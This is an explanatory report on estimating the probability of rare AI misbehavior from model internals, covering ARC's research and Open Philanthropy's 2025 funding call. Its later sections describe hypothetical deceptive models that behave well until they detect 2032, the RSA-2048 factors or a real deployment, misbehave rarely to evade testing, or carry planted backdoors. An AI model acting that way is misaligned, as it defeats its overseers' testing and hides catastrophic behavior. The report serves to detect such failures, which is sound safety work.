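# Estimating Rare AI Misbehavior from Model Internals: The Research Problem and Its Funding

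## Why rare misbehavior is hard to measure

Low-probability estimation is the problem of working out how often a model's output will have some property that is too rare to appear in a feasible number of random tests. In AI safety, the property is usually harmful. A language model might respond acceptably to nearly every request but dangerously to one in a billion, and its developers would very probably release it without having seen a dangerous response.

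The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, took up the problem for language models in 2024. Its goal, according to its overview *Competing with sampling*, is an algorithm that estimates a network's behavior from an explanation of the network's structure. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose founding partner was Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, invited proposals on the problem in 2025 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. Both organizations were interested in the possibility that a model's internal numbers contain information about rare failures that is missing from any number of outputs researchers could practically collect.

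### The problem stated formally

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem with three objects:

- an input distribution D, which assigns a probability to every possible input;
- a model M, which turns an input x into an output M(x);
- a yes/no property C, where C(M(x)) = 1 if the output has the property and 0 if it does not.

The quantity to estimate is

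Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random input from D.

This probability is the share of D made up of triggering inputs, meaning inputs where the behavior occurs. A model's failure rate is therefore defined only relative to some D.

A program has to be able to evaluate C, but Wu and Hilton point out that the program may itself be a language model. For example, "the model writes buggy code" becomes a formal property if C asks GPT-4 whether the output contains bugs and checks whether the reply ends in yes. Catastrophes are harder to detect. In the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, C is a detector that flags any suggested action that would cause large-scale harm, and ARC says there that it does not know how to build a reliable enough one. Estimation methods take C as given, so its mistakes carry over into the estimate.

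M's internal computations matter too. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list (about 48,000 of them in the small models that Wu and Hilton tested). The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token on the list, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. A model that always outputs the top-scoring token gives the same output every time it gets the same input. Chatbots usually pick the next token at random, with higher-logit tokens more likely to be picked. The model computes the logits from the input through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers that these layers compute are called activations. A gradient measures how fast one number in the network, such as the logit for "tree", would change if another number changed slightly. The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a rough guide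 to which change of wording would raise that logit most.

The definition also covers models that choose tokens at random. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk of October 2025, Hilton notes that one can treat the random bits as part of the input, which leaves M deterministic. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead hold one request fixed and estimate how often the model's random answers to it are harmful. The mathematics is the same, but the rare event is a harmful answer to a known request, whereas for Wu and Hilton it is an unusual input.

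### What counting can establish

The obvious method, naive sampling, is to run the model on n random inputs from D and report the fraction on which the behavior occurs. This works when the behavior's probability is well above 1/n. When the probability is well below 1/n, the estimate is almost always zero, and as Wu and Hilton remark, we can't tell from a zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

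They allowed their own estimators a budget of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, runs of the model. If the behavior has probability p on each run, the chance that none of those runs shows it is (1 − p)^65,536, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.6 in 100,000. A tester who sees no occurrences can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below that figure. A rate just under it would still produce about 46,000 occurrences in a billion uses.

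Measuring a rate takes more runs than bounding it. If a behavior occurs with probability p per run, it occurs np times on average in n runs. The count varies by chance by about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). Getting that error down to 10% takes around 100 occurrences, which at a rate of one in a billion means about 100 billion runs.

| True probability | Chance of at least one hit in 65,536 runs | Runs needed for a 10% error |
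|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 48% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.3% | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0066% | 100 billion |

A single hit also misleads. If a behavior occurs once in a billion runs on average, about one in every 15,000 batches of 65,536 runs will contain a hit, and the estimate from that batch will be about 15,000 times too high. More hardware doesn't remove the difficulty. Hilton defines the hard cases relative to the compute budget, so for someone who can do a billion runs, they are events rarer than one in a billion.

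### Why anyone cares about events this rare

Users put far more inputs through a model than its testers do. Angell and colleagues observe that language models answer billions of queries a day. If each of a billion uses carries an independent one-in-a-billion chance of the behavior, the probability of at least one occurrence is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000, or about 63%. Measuring that one-in-a-billion chance would take about a hundred times as many runs.

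Angell and colleagues imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and equate the chance of at least one such answer with the expected number, which is one. The average is indeed one a day, but the chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%. Their general point still holds, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives it as a rule of thumb that a deployment of a million queries has to account for the one-in-a-million query. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise expect events that are almost impossible to observe in testing to occur with some regularity after release.

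For most errors, one bad answer in a billion would hardly matter. High volume makes such rare failures a concern only when the harm is so grave that a single occurrence is unacceptable, a condition Wu and Hilton state explicitly. They add that ordinary training cannot be relied on to make these failures rare enough, because some systems will process many more inputs in use than in training.

Hilton's first consideration is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model gets in training or testing and those it gets in use. Suppose an odd string of text triggers the behavior and appears in one test input in a billion. If somebody posts the string online and one request in 10,000 soon contains it, the failure rate rises by a factor of 100,000 even though the model hasn't changed. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, are shifts of this sort. A shift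 can also occur without an adversary, as in goal misgeneralization, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new circumstances. In deceptive alignment, the hypothesized case of a model that behaves well only when it believes it is being trained or tested, deployment itself would be the shift.

If the inputs a model receives in use differ from D, a probability under D may be a poor guide to its behavior in use. When an audience member raised this objection, Hilton answered that adversarial training (searching for inputs that cause bad behavior and training on them) faces the same difficulty, because someone still has to come up with plausible situations. He was not sure that this settled the matter, and it does not fully resolve the objection. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that an estimate for one fixed distribution may be highly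 uninformative about practice.

It proposes making D broader. Testers could add noise to training inputs, or have another AI system modify them, until D gives the dangerous inputs a nonzero probability. At the extreme, a uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes every triggering input, but nearly all of its inputs are gibberish that no user would type. Broadening D also spreads its probability over more inputs, which is a large part of why the probabilities estimated in this field are so small. With a deliberately broad D, the estimate becomes evidence about whether triggering inputs exist, rather than a forecast of how often users will encounter the behavior.

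### Importance sampling

Statisticians have a standard tool for rare events, importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution in which the event is common and then corrects for the switch. Write p(x) for the probability of input x under D, and q(x) for its probability under the new distribution. The target is a sum over all inputs:

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] = Σ p(x) · C(M(x))

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

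Σ p(x) · C(M(x)) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · C(M(x))

The right-hand side is an average under q, so the tester can estimate it by sampling from q, giving each hit the weight p(x)/q(x), counting each miss as zero and taking the mean. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true probability.

Suppose the behavior has a single trigger, with a probability of one in a million under D, and the tester builds a q that produces the trigger half the time. Each run that hits the trigger gets a weight of one in a million divided by one half, or two in a million. In 100 runs about 50 are hits, so the mean is 50 × 0.000002 / 100, which equals the true probability of one in a million. The error is about 10%. Naive sampling needs 100 million runs to get the same error.

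The distribution q must give a positive probability to every triggering input that D can produce, a condition that Angell and colleagues state as shared support between the two distributions. But the estimate can still be far off if that probability is too small. Suppose the example has a second one-in-a-million trigger that the tester doesn't know about. Half of q goes to the known trigger and the other half follows D, so the unknown trigger comes up about once in two million draws. A test of 1,000 runs will nearly always give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true figure. In about one in 2,000 such tests, the second trigger turns up with a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to around 0.002, a thousand times too high. The estimator is still unbiased because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

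The ideal q would contain only triggering inputs, in the same proportions as D. Every weight would then equal the true probability, so one run would be enough to find it. But the tester would have to know the triggering inputs already to build such a q, and Angell and colleagues note that sampling from it is generally intractable. Practical methods approximate it instead. Hilton describes the compromise as concentrating on the rare cases while staying representative of them, because a q that concentrates on a tiny subset of them produces enormous weights for the others.

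Importance sampling therefore requires a way to find triggering inputs, preferably of every kind. This makes it closely related to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to discover its failures. Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can be converted into an estimator if the ratios p(x)/q(x) can be computed. If the search finds no triggering inputs, the estimate is zero, and the tester is no better off than with naive sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that such searches often find no triggering input for the rarest outputs.

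### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

White-box methods use a model's weights, gradients or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Some methods of each kind have to find an input that triggers the misbehavior, and others don't.

| | Needs a triggering input | Does not need one |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box** | Naive sampling; red-teaming by trying out prompts | Extrapolation from output probabilities |
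| **White-box** | Gradient-guided search; importance sampling built on it | Activation extrapolation |

In activation extrapolation, the tester records the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to these records, and calculates how much of the distribution lies in the region where the behavior would occur. Wu and Hilton call this approach "non-constructive" in slides from March 2025, because it can yield a probability even if no run lands in that region. But the tester has to make an assumption about the shape of the distribution far out in its tail, where there is no data.

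A tester can make the same kind of bet without using the model's internals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* scores each test query by how readily it elicits the behavior, fits a line to the ten highest scores, and extends the line to queries rarer than any in the test set.

The two distinctions differ most clearly for gradient-guided search. It is white-box because it reads gradients from inside the network to decide which tokens to swap, but it produces nothing until it finds an input that triggers the behavior. Even specialists use the terms differently. Hilton classes his own gradient-based importance sampling as black-box because people call ordinary training black-box although it also uses gradients, and he concedes that the split is "a little bit arbitrary". When he reports that black-box methods are currently ahead, he means methods that search for triggering inputs. In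 its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving worries that the space of inputs is too large for these methods to search exhaustively, and that even a search with gradients may miss the worst inputs.

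## What Open Philanthropy asked researchers to do

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research over five months, and substantially more if enough good applications came in. Applicants had until April 15, 2025 to submit a 300-word expression of interest, though Open Philanthropy accepted late ones until July 15 and held them to a higher standard. Grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing credits to a new research organization. Open Philanthropy encouraged even people who had barely thought about the topics to apply, and it described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for such funding.

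The call covers 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred eight as favorites and marked three where applicants would find it hard to persuade. It cautioned that the list leaned toward subjects its evaluators knew.

Open Philanthropy starred "White-box estimation of rare misbehavior" in its request for proposals. In its detailed guide to the research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025; TAIS is short for technical AI safety), it ranks the topic as a favorite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. The topic belongs to a cluster called "Trust from first principles". Open Philanthropy argues that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of validated theories about how they work, and that AI needs something similar, especially if systems become far more capable than humans. The only other area in the cluster is the theory of what kinds of networks training tends to produce.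 In describing that area, Open Philanthropy says it usually prefers thorough experiments to theorizing, except on questions that experiments alone can't answer. One example it gives is questions that require an exhaustive search over inputs, and whether a model has some extremely rare failure is such a question.

### The reasoning and the wish list

Open Philanthropy argues that an AI may behave egregiously only in situations that testers have trouble finding but that arise naturally in deployment, where the inputs differ from those in testing. It adds that searches, even gradient-guided ones, may miss the worst inputs. But access to the model's internal mechanisms "may make it possible to estimate the probability of rare bad outcomes". For the fuller argument, the guide refers applicants to Gabriel Wu and to Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC.

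Open Philanthropy's concern is distribution shift. It describes failures that are rare before release and common afterwards, and doesn't mention the volume of queries. It adopts Wu and Hilton's definition of the problem but doesn't advise researchers on how to choose an input distribution. That choice matters because an estimate can reveal the risk of such failures only if the distribution includes the dangerous situations.

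Unlike many areas in the guide, this one has no eligibility criteria, only features that would count in a proposal's favor. Open Philanthropy was most excited about improvements to activation extrapolation, because these methods may keep working when a behavior is too rare, or has preconditions too complex, for importance sampling to find. The guide notes that Wu and Hilton had found importance sampling more accurate on their benchmark, so this was a hope about what activation extrapolation could do. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted researchers to draw on interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. For example, they might work on a model that interpretability researchers had already examined, or use what is known about how activations are distributed.

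The guide's discussion of latent adversarial training, a method that searches for activations instead of inputs that lead to bad behavior, suggests why this could be difficult. Open Philanthropy notes there that inputs that cause rare, egregious behavior may be especially likely to produce activations far from those in the training data. A distribution fitted to ordinary activations is least reliable in that region. Open Philanthropy therefore asks for better models of how activations are distributed, which would also help activation extrapolation.

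Better importance sampling interested the funder "to a lesser degree", as a way to explore how far such methods can go. It suggested several techniques:

- Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a one-in-a-billion event, a tester might set nine thresholds, each passed by a tenth of the cases that passed the one before, and multiply the nine fractions.
- Twisted sequential Monte Carlo writes many texts in parallel, token by token, and shifts effort toward the unfinished texts that look most likely to end in the rare output.
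- Adding noise to a model's activations may make the rare behavior more frequent.

Open Philanthropy wrote that internals may help and that searches may miss things, but it did not claim that only interpretability can succeed, and it was willing to pay for better searches. It kept the topic out of its separate cluster on model transparency because it hoped to get the safety benefits of interpretability without anyone having to understand a particular model in full detail. An estimator that processes millions of activations and returns an accurate probability would satisfy the call even if nobody could explain the result.

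### Why estimation suits a test of interpretability

Open Philanthropy wrote in the request that real-world applications of interpretability had been limited, and that there were few known cases where interpretability methods outperformed black-box ones. The guide gives the example of Durmus and colleagues, who tried to reduce a model's bias by adjusting features inside it and did no better than with prompt engineering.

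Open Philanthropy therefore starred another area, "Applications of white-box techniques", in which it invited researchers to try these techniques on useful and realistic tasks. The listed tasks include low-probability estimation, steering a model's behavior, and finding adversarial inputs. Applicants in this area had to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available, and Open Philanthropy noted that a mixture might work better than either alone. It expected many of the goals to be out of reach for current interpretability techniques, and also wanted research into why those techniques fail.

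The guide doesn't explain why low-probability estimation is a good choice, but its other sections suggest an answer. In one of them, Open Philanthropy complains that interpretability researchers don't agree on how to measure progress or on what counts as evidence for a claim about a model's internals. A probability estimate is easier to score than an account of what some group of activations represents, which can be persuasive and wrong. If the true rate is one in ten million and a method returns one in a thousand, the method is off by a factor of 10,000, however convincing the theory behind it.

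The task also has a baseline with a known limit, because researchers can calculate in advance how rare an event naive sampling can measure with a given number of runs. Steering has no such baseline, since someone may always write a better prompt. But importance sampling can also beat naive sampling, and nobody has a formula for how far a better search could go. The sampling work that Open Philanthropy ranked lower is therefore quite important to the comparison. Unless researchers push the searches as far as they can, activation extrapolation may win only because the baseline was weak.

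Open Philanthropy, like Hilton, counts Wu and Hilton's gradient-based importance sampling as a black-box technique, even though it uses the model's internals to compute gradients. Good results for "black-box" methods on this task therefore may not come from methods that ignore the internals.

### Checking estimates against brute force

Open Philanthropy also asked for settings where brute-force sampling can feasibly measure the rare event, so that researchers can check their more efficient estimates against ground truth. But the failures that motivate the research are too rare to appear in any feasible sample, so researchers can't check their estimates of those failures this way.

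Wu and Hilton's benchmark works around the problem with unequal budgets. The estimators get 65,536 runs of a small model, while the ground truth comes from 2³² runs, or about 4.3 billion. The estimators therefore face events that are far too rare for them to count but common enough for the larger sample to contain. Even that sample has limits. Parulekar and Liu, who reused the benchmark, calculate that at one in a billion the ground truth rests on about four hits and has a relative error of about 48%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

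| True probability | Expected hits in 2³² runs | Relative error of the ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 43,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 430 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.3 | 48% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.004 | No usable estimate (almost always zero hits) |

For a large model, where each run costs far more, brute force gives out sooner.

A method that scores well in the upper rows may not be as accurate in the bottom row. A fitted tail that matches the data down to one in a billion can still be wrong below that. A behavior that appears in four billion random tries also probably has simpler preconditions than the behaviors Open Philanthropy was worried about.

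Planted behaviors offer a partial solution. Another starred area in the guide is backdoored models, which researchers deliberately train to misbehave on certain inputs. Open Philanthropy compares them to a "challenge trial" for safety methods. It doesn't connect them to probability estimation, but researchers who choose both the trigger and the input distribution can calculate how often the trigger will appear.

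Suppose inputs consist of independently drawn tokens, and the trigger is four particular tokens at the start, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The trigger then occurs in one input in a trillion. Researchers can insert it into 10,000 random inputs and count how often the model misbehaves. If it does so on 98% of them, the planted behavior has a probability of about 0.98 in a trillion, which is too small to estimate in practice by drawing inputs at random.

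The model's total failure rate has a second part, though:

Pr[bad] = Pr[trigger] · Pr[bad, given trigger] + Pr[no trigger] · Pr[bad, given no trigger]

The model may also misbehave when the full trigger is absent. Inputs with exactly three of the four tokens occur about four times in a billion, so if the model misbehaves on a tenth of them, they add about 400 times as much to the total probability of misbehavior as the trigger does. Researchers can also construct these near misses and measure how often the model misbehaves on them. For inputs that don't resemble the trigger, they have to sample at random and count failures, and 4.3 billion runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.7 in a billion. Planting a trigger therefore gives a lower bound on the true probability, and gives the exact value only if the model never misbehaves without the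 trigger.

A network that carries out a known algorithm would reduce this doubt, because its designers could derive when the behavior occurs. Open Philanthropy wanted such networks for its interpretability benchmarks. It noted that in an existing set of them, each part of the algorithm has its own component, and it asked for more realistic networks.

A fixed phrase is also an easy kind of trigger. Open Philanthropy preferred backdoors that respond to a shift in the kind of input, whose natural frequency is harder to calculate. Researchers could set the frequency by hand, drawing from the unusual kind of input once in a trillion draws and from ordinary inputs otherwise. But no method that learns about the inputs only from samples could pass this test, because its samples would almost certainly look the same if the frequency were one in a quadrillion.

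### Grants and other funders

It is hard to tell which work in this area the call funded. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge partial support from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, but don't name a call. Their work fits the wish list closely, since they apply a form of multilevel splitting to activations and test it on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists a grant of $94,600 to Johns Hopkins University, where Anqi Liu is a professor. The grant paid for her release from teaching so that she could "explore and prepare for AI safety work", and for a retreat with her doctoral students. The listing mentions neither the call nor rare misbehavior. This may be the support the paper acknowledges, or there may have been another grant.

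There is no known record of an award to ARC under this call, or of any grant with low-probability estimation as its stated purpose. This is only weak evidence that no such grant was made, because public descriptions of grants can be a sentence long and omit the call behind them. Some awards funded related subjects, also with no stated link to the call. Good Ventures lists $1.65 million over three years for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, led by Scott Aaronson at the University of Texas at Austin. According to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*, Coefficient Giving is funding the pair to work on adversarial training in a model's latent space (its activations).

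Coefficient Giving has also funded alignment theory more broadly. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an award for theory and rigorous experiments that is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call. Of that award, $52 million is conditional on hiring and computing needs. The announcement doesn't mention estimating rare behavior.

In its guide, Open Philanthropy also directs applicants interested in rare misbehavior to the SAFE-AI program of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The program's draft agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), includes the question of how statistics, theoretical computer science or the science of measurement could provide "quantifiable levels of assurance". An estimator of rare failures would be a reasonable answer, though the agenda doesn't mention low-probability estimation. The agenda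 excludes automated red-teaming, which is closely related to importance sampling. It also excludes catastrophic risk, where one-in-a-billion failures matter most, so an applicant would probably have had to work on milder failures.

Two years later, in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), Schmidt Sciences asked directly whether researchers can estimate the probability of consequential failures that may never appear in a finite test set, and how they should communicate the uncertainty. In the accompanying call, Schmidt Sciences (2026) offered up to $5 million per project over one to three years, with proposals due on May 17, 2026. The question does not require researchers to use a model's internals, so a team that extrapolated only from outputs could also apply.

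## The argument for using model internals

Open Philanthropy's call condenses an argument that Mark Xu made at greater length in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in September 2024. Xu argues that some dangerous behavior will be too rare for anyone to find by trying inputs, but that researchers might still detect it from the model's structure. He was proposing a direction for research, and ARC's own methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

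### The engineering assistant

Xu imagines a powerful AI that reads a description of an engineering project and suggests an action. Its owners want help with many projects, but it must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. He calls a behavior catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. By that standard, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic.

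The owners have a detector, C, that flags catastrophic suggestions. Xu assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, and that the owners can find a useful assistant that never sets it off. He also assumes that C is practical to run during training but not on every output afterwards. If the owners could check every output, they might block each flagged action, although Xu notes that blocking could itself be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative.

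The usual remedy is adversarial training on the catastrophic inputs a red team finds. Xu describes several ways this can fail. Users may stumble on inputs the red team never considered, or attackers may search with more resources than the red team had. The assistant may also behave well on purpose whenever it suspects it is in training.

Xu then treats the red team's method of producing inputs as defining a distribution, so developers can ask how likely the method is to produce a catastrophic input, even if it never has. Suppose the chance is one in a trillion per attempt. After a million attempts, the red team will almost certainly have found nothing, just as it would with a perfectly safe assistant. Developers could distinguish the two assistants by estimating the probability.

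### Estimating without a bad input

Xu gives a simple example of how such an estimate might work. Suppose C converts each suggested action into a list of numbers and flags the action only if the result is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Researchers look inside the model for features that push the result in each direction, and find that each feature is active on 1% of inputs. Ordinary sampling is enough to measure 1%. If the 20 features are independent, the probability that all of them are active together is

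(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

The researchers get this number without running the model on a single catastrophic input.

But this estimate assumes that the features are independent. If one underlying condition switches on all 20, the true probability is 1/100, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10³⁸. A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post expected this to be fairly common, because networks often collect many pieces of evidence for a single fact. Missing a correlation can also make the estimate too high. The commenter gave the example of a model that will invent fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but never gives real ones. Xu agreed with these points and thought it "not that likely that everything pans out as hoped".

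A more systematic method tracks the whole input distribution through the network. Xu treats the model and the detector as one long network and approximates the activations at each layer with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions defined by the average of each activation and the covariance of each pair. The estimator uses the Gaussian at one layer to calculate the averages and covariances at the next, fits a new Gaussian to them, and continues to the output, where it calculates the probability that C equals 1.

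Xu considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, and illustrates why with an example from his colleague Thomas Read. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes/no function h(x), which is "yes" for half of all inputs, and passes on both x and the answer. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers match. The answers always match, so the network always outputs 1. An estimator that can't account for how h depends on x treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a 1 as 0.5. If the network had 40 different checks of this kind and required all of them to pass, the estimate would be about one in a trillion for an event that always happens. Xu concludes that an estimator has to model the layers together and detect when two of them perform the same computation.

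A sparse autoencoder, an existing interpretability tool, is a small network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features. Researchers normally train it on samples, so if the samples contain no catastrophic inputs, it may never learn the features that matter for catastrophe. Xu proposes a version whose training objective researchers could calculate over a broad distribution instead of measuring on samples. But the objective would still mostly reward describing typical behavior well, and a feature for "lethality" might be almost useless for that. Xu leaves the choice of a better objective open.

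The same commenter asked why these methods should do better than adversarial training. The methods closely resemble techniques from certified robustness, a field in which researchers prove limits on how far changes to an input can alter a network's output. The commenter's understanding was that the field's estimates are very weak. Xu replied that ARC wants a best guess instead of a proof. A proof has to allow for every possibility at each layer, so its bounds widen quickly, whereas a best guess can be based on the likely case. He conceded that it's hard to know whether a best guess is any good.

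### The model that waits for 2032

These methods are meant mainly for deceptive alignment. Hilton asks his audience to imagine a model that works out the year from the dates on the newspaper articles it receives. The model does exactly what its developers want until it concludes that 2032 has arrived, and then does something completely different.

To expose this by testing, a tester has to give the model convincing evidence that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on old articles probably won't work, because a capable model may detect that the news doesn't fit the new dates and infer that it is being tested. Someone who could examine the model's internals might instead find the branch in the computation where the two behaviors separate and disable it.

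Low-probability estimation makes the tester's job easier because testers can use a distribution of documents instead of writing one convincing forgery. They can't predict who will be president in 2032, for example, but they can randomize the name and other unknown details. If three details matter and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking right, about one document in a billion will pass the model's checks. Hilton imagines an estimator that finds three neurons, each checking one detail, and determines that the model behaves badly if all three fire. The estimator wouldn't have to identify what makes any of them fire.

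An audience member asked whether the probability still mattered, or whether the real aim was to find the 2032 feature. Hilton answered that ARC sees the problem as a way to motivate algorithms that search a model's structure for such possibilities. On this view, an accurate estimate is less important than what the algorithm must find to produce it.

Xu adds that even a skilled deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for real use. Such a model is therefore more likely than a benign one to behave catastrophically during testing, although the difference may be far too small to detect by sampling. The difference shrinks as the model gets better at recognizing tests. A model that misjudges 1% of tests, and always misbehaves when it does, has a 99% chance of misbehaving at least once in 500 tests. To have an even chance of getting through 65,536 tests, it must misjudge fewer than about one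 in 95,000. A model that is only fairly good at recognizing tests can therefore evade sampling only if it also holds back until it is almost certain that the situation is real.

A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily have bad intentions, since it may behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But this ability makes clean test results less informative, because they show how the model acts on inputs it may take for tests, and developers want to know how it acts on inputs it does not take for tests.

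A model could even get through training without recognizing anything. Xu points out in a footnote that it could misbehave at random with a small, constant probability, and that models usually process more inputs in use than in training. At a rate of one in 100 billion, a model would have a 1% chance of misbehaving during a billion training inputs, but would misbehave about ten times in a trillion uses.

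### A wide distribution and a strict definition

Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could check for deceptive alignment by estimating how often a model behaves catastrophically on a broad distribution of inputs. The distribution would have to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. To prevent false alarms, developers would also need to define catastrophic behavior so strictly that a model couldn't exhibit it by accident.

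The definition matters because strange inputs sometimes produce strange outputs even from a harmless model. Suppose the wide distribution fools a deceptive model once in 10¹⁵ inputs, and C flags any output that names a dangerous chemical. If harmless models name one once in a million inputs, both kinds of model will have a rate of about one in a million, so the estimate can't be used to tell them apart. Now suppose C flags only a complete, workable plan for a weapon. A harmless model would have to get so many details right by accident that its rate might be 10⁻⁶⁰. Even a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would then be strong evidence that a model can produce such plans deliberately.

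This is why Xu thinks the estimates needn't be accurate. If the true rates were 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻¹⁵, an estimator could overestimate the first and underestimate the second by a factor of 10²⁰ each and still rank the models correctly. The ranking would be reversed if both errors were as large as the factor of 10³⁸ that a common cause produced in the example with 20 features.

A deceptive model might also wait for a signal that testers have almost no chance of including in their tests. In a post on low-probability estimation, David Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher, recounts an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. A model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that nobody has factored. The model can easily check the factors once someone finds them, but testers can't produce them in advance. If they insert random 1,024-bit numbers, their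 chance of hitting a factor is around one in 10³⁰⁸. Matolcsi argues that training against this probability would have no effect on the model's plan, because the training signal would be lost in noise.

Hilton mentions that testers might get around this by defining a distribution by a property, even if they can't produce examples from it. They could estimate the probability of bad behavior on "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048" if they had an estimator that could handle such a description, but they would still have to guess that RSA-2048 was the signal. Xu also acknowledges the problem and says that the estimator would have to understand future inputs as well as the AI does, but neither he nor Hilton has a method for that.

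### Hash functions and trained models

Wu and Hilton also use an example from cryptography in which estimating a probability is much easier than finding an example of the event. SHA-256 is a hash function, a program that turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a given hash. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and the rare event is one particular hash. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, and finding an input that produces the chosen one would take roughly that many tries. At a billion billion tries per second, this would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years. Importance sampling would find no such input and would estimate the probability as zero.

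The estimate, on the other hand, takes one line. If the output behaves like a random string, then

Pr[hash = h] ≈ 1/2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷⁷.

Researchers can check the assumption on events that are easier to sample. A random string has about a one in a million chance of starting with 20 zeros, so if the assumption holds, hashing 100 million random inputs should give about 95 hashes that do. For 60 zeros the probability is about one in 10¹⁸, so researchers have to rely on the assumption.

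Suppose, however, that the inputs are random 128-bit strings. There are only 2¹²⁸ of them, so nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ hashes can never occur. A particular hash almost certainly has a probability of zero, and if it can occur, its probability is at least 2⁻¹²⁸. The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is therefore correct on average over all hashes but wrong for each one. It is sensible for setting odds, but a developer concerned with safety can't use it to determine whether a catastrophic input exists.

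Xu's post contains a similar example from Eric Neyman of ARC. A function has a 50% chance of being 0 everywhere, and otherwise equals 1 on exactly one of its N inputs. No feasible computation can determine which. A reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input gives 1 is 1/(2N), although the true value is either 0 or 1/N.

Trained models are a harder case, because training gives a network structure that a random function doesn't have. Xu says that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate. He explains the problem with logical formulas. Suppose the assistant acts catastrophically when its input, read as a list of true and false values, satisfies a formula with 100 clauses. Each clause contains three conditions, such as "x₄ is true" or "x₇ is false", and at least one of them must hold. A random input satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8,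 so if the clauses are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

(7/8)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 in a million.

Xu notes that this kind of calculation gives the exact average over randomly chosen formulas. But suppose training produces a formula in which every clause contains the condition "x₁ is true". Half of all inputs satisfy that condition and therefore the whole formula. The true probability is then at least 1/2, so the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 300,000.

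Xu answers that the estimator should account for how training selected the formula. Training found the formula with a finite amount of computation, which he treats as proof that an efficient process can have the relevant information. ARC hopes to start with an estimate that assumes the model is random, then revise it step by step using the information that went into producing the model. ARC develops this idea in its theory of heuristic arguments.

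That argument is incomplete because, although training can build a dangerous structure with a practical amount of computation, recognizing that structure in the finished weights may be much harder, especially if someone has deliberately obfuscated the network. The hash example supports a narrower claim, that a good estimate is possible without finding a triggering input. Treating the hash function's output as random works because no hidden cause favors the chosen hash. The 2032 model does have a hidden cause of the misbehavior, so an estimator that treated the relevant branch as random noise would miss the danger entirely.

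### Training against an estimate

Wu and Hilton also propose using an estimate to make a model safer, by training the model to lower the estimated probability of the behavior. Developers could do this by gradient descent, for instance, if the estimate varies smoothly with the model's weights. With importance sampling, only inputs that trigger the behavior contribute to the estimate, so lowering it means finding those inputs and training the model to respond differently, which is essentially adversarial training. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero and the developers have nothing to train on.

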